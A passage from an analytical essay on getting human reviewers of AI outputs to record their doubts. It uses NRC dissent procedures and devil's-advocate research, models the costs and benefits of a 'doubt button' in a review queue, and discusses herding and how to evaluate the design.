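When the NRC released the study, it blacked out the figures from its surveys of objectors, because there were so few objectors that the figures might identify them. Lochbaum (2018), a critic at the Union of Concerned Scientists, disputes this in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. Lochbaum had obtained an uncensored page on the differing opinions, and its percentages suggest that nine people answered in 2013. There may have been only one respondent in 2016, when 100 percent reported a negative consequence. Whether or not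 the NRC was right to black out the figures, publishing counts without names works badly when hardly anyone objects.

The procedures are also slow, and differing opinions have sometimes taken years to resolve. Lutz and Cole gathered the views of former NRC commissioners, managers and staff, and heard that the procedures pull people away from more important safety work. Harrison sorted more than 400 complaints about the two procedures. People who had filed objections worried mostly about whether the procedures worked, and the managers who decided the cases were mostly concerned with how long they took.

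In March 2026, the NRC shortened its deadlines for answering objections. Refusals to concur had taken 59 business days and should now take 11 to 15. For differing opinions, the target fell from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Staff now rank each objection by its importance to safety and spend more time on the serious ones. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 days, but that is too few to tell whether faster answers are as good as slower ones.

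Some of the delay may be unnecessary, because Lutz and Cole were told that some filers don't want to overturn the decision and only want their view on record. A doubt button would let these filers record their view in a second, and leave the full procedure for those who think the decision must change.

Harrison also offers a little evidence for visibility. The Food and Drug Administration reported better staff survey results after making differing opinions much more visible, though the evaluation includes no figures.

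### Real dissenters and appointed ones

If nobody objects, an organization might appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group's view. The role should carry little risk, because the person was asked to disagree. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether a devil's advocate works as well as real disagreement, and describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

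In one experiment, four people at a table communicated only by computer about how much compensation an injured person should get. Each participant favored a low award and saw messages that seemed to come from the other three but had been written in advance by the researchers. In some groups, one of the three seemed to argue for a high award. The arguments were identical, but some participants believed they were the person's real opinion and others believed the experimenter had asked for them. Afterwards, participants who thought the dissent was real listed thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who thought they had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in support of their own position.

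Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tried to make the devil's advocate role more convincing. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and some had an advocate who was known to believe what she was arguing. She did not improve the number or quality of the solutions people proposed afterwards, but a dissenter whom nobody had asked to object did.

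The "real" dissenter in that experiment was also an accomplice typing from a script, so the difference came from whether listeners thought the objection was spontaneous. If a manager tells one reviewer a week to find fault with the AI, colleagues may therefore treat the objections as part of the job and defend the output more firmly.

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) measured whether decisions were correct, which more balanced thoughts and more solutions do not guarantee. Groups of three chose among four job candidates. In most groups, each member had only part of the information, so they could identify the best candidate only by pooling what they knew.

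| Members' views before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All favored the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, but nobody favored the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one favored the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement helped groups even when every member was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and brought up more of the facts. A mistaken doubt about an AI's output might also help if it gets people talking, but registering that doubt with a click would not help if no discussion followed.

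Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also cite reviews which found that devil's advocates do raise the quality of group decisions. This is compatible with Nemeth's results if, in some tasks, a devil's advocate is better than no opposition but worse than a sincere opponent. Neither these experiments nor the evidence from pilots and nuclear regulators involved AI. Reviewers who work through a queue alone may respond to dissent differently from people who discuss a decision as a group.

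### A doubt button in a queue of 1,000 outputs

Team A, from the example at the start, approved 970 of 1,000 outputs. Thirty of those were wrong, and its reviewers had noticed 20 of the 30 without reporting them. Suppose the organization adds a doubt button, and staff can still correct an approved output without harm for a week. Reviewers press the button on 80 of the outputs they approve. They flag 16 of the errors they would have kept quiet about, and 64 outputs that turn out to be fine. (The original example left out unspoken doubts about correct outputs, but real reviewers would have some.)

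A second person spends 20 minutes checking each doubted output and two minutes writing a reply. An error nobody catches takes four hours to fix later. For now, we assume that the second person is never wrong.

| | No button | 80 doubts | 300 doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors among the doubts | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Errors left among approved outputs | 30 | 14 | 14 |
| Hours spent on checks and replies | 0 | 29 | 110 |
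| Hours of later repairs avoided | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| Net hours saved | 0 | 35 | −46 |

With 80 doubts, the button roughly halves the errors that get through and saves 35 hours. Checking 80 approved outputs at random would have found only two or three errors.

Each check takes 22 minutes and each error caught saves 240, so the button saves time overall as long as more than about 9 percent of doubts are right. With 16 errors to find, that means fewer than about 174 doubts. In the last column, reviewers press the button 220 more times, always on correct outputs, and the organization loses time. If each error did ten times as much damage, checking even 300 doubts would be well worth the time.

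False alarms do more harm if the organization can't add staff. Suppose it has 30 hours for checks, enough for about 81 doubts. It finds all 16 errors when reviewers log 80 doubts, but only about four when they log 300 and the checker picks at random. Almost 220 doubts then get no answer. This leaves the reviewers who logged them worse off than if they had no button, because it confirms their suspicion that nobody is listening.

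False alarms also give the second person more chances to spoil good outputs. Suppose they recognize 80 percent of real errors and wrongly change 5 percent of good outputs. If they check 80 doubted outputs, they fix about 13 errors and spoil 3 good outputs. If they check 300, they still fix about 13 but spoil 14, leaving slightly more errors than if nobody had checked.

If flagging takes no effort and nobody minds a false alarm, reviewers have a reason to flag everything, so they can say they raised a doubt if an error turns up. The organization could ask for one more click to show which part of the output looks wrong, or let reviewers mark a doubt as slight or serious so that the checker can start with the serious ones. It could also tell each reviewer privately how often their doubts proved right. A daily limit on flags would be cruder, and reviewers might save their flags for errors that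 never came.

The same button would do almost nothing for Team B, which had no unspoken doubts, so it is also a fairly easy way to test for them. If a team rarely presses the button but keeps missing planted errors, hidden doubt is probably not its main problem.

### When visible doubts start a herd

Making doubts visible could make reviewers distrust a good system. Suppose 10 percent of an AI's outputs are wrong, and a typical reviewer doubts 30 percent of the wrong outputs and about 8 percent of the right ones. If one reviewer doubts an output, the chance it is wrong rises to about 30 percent. If two reviewers doubt it independently, the chance is about 62 percent.

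Now suppose the second reviewer saw the first one's doubt and copied it. The chance of an error is still 30 percent, but a third person who sees two doubts will think it is 62 percent and reject an output that is probably right. As more people copy the doubt, the evidence will seem to grow, though only the first reviewer examined the output.

To keep reviewers from copying each other's doubts, the organization should hide doubts about an output until everyone assigned to it has given a verdict. Monthly counts for the whole tool can also lead reviewers to follow one another, because "40 of our 60 reviewers have doubts" sounds damning even if most of the doubts were unfounded. The organization should publish the results of the checks alongside these counts. It would also have to explain the results, because Team A's reviewers were right in only 16 of 80 doubts, which sounds like failure but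 is twice the rate needed to justify the checks.

### How to tell whether it worked

A higher override rate would not show that any of these designs had worked. Suppose Team A's objections rise from 30 to 50 in 1,000. If the 20 new objections are to the errors its reviewers used to keep quiet about, the number of errors that get through falls from 30 to 10. If all 20 are to correct outputs, all 30 errors still get through and reviewers also reject 20 more correct outputs. The rate could also rise because the AI had got worse. Harrison reached the same conclusion about the NRC, where formal objections can go up or down for good or bad reasons.

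The most direct measure is the gap between what reviewers say in confidence and what they put on record. Before the button was added, an outside researcher who asked reviewers about a sample of approved outputs would have found doubts about two thirds of the errors in it. Afterwards, most such doubts should be in the log. The organization can also compare how many planted errors and how many correct outputs reviewers flag before and after the change.

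An organization that lets reviewers log doubts should keep checking that doubted outputs are wrong more often than randomly chosen ones. It should also track how long doubts take to be answered and what share of reviewers have ever logged one. If three reviewers out of 60 log nearly all the doubts, the other 57 may still be keeping quiet about theirs.

Finally, the organization should find out what happens to reviewers who object. The NRC's inspector general could see that some objectors' ratings had fallen but could not tell why. An organization could compare the later pay, hours and ratings of reviewers who logged many accurate doubts with those of colleagues who did similar work and logged few. If the objectors fare worse, reviewers will probably notice before the organization does and stop logging their doubts.
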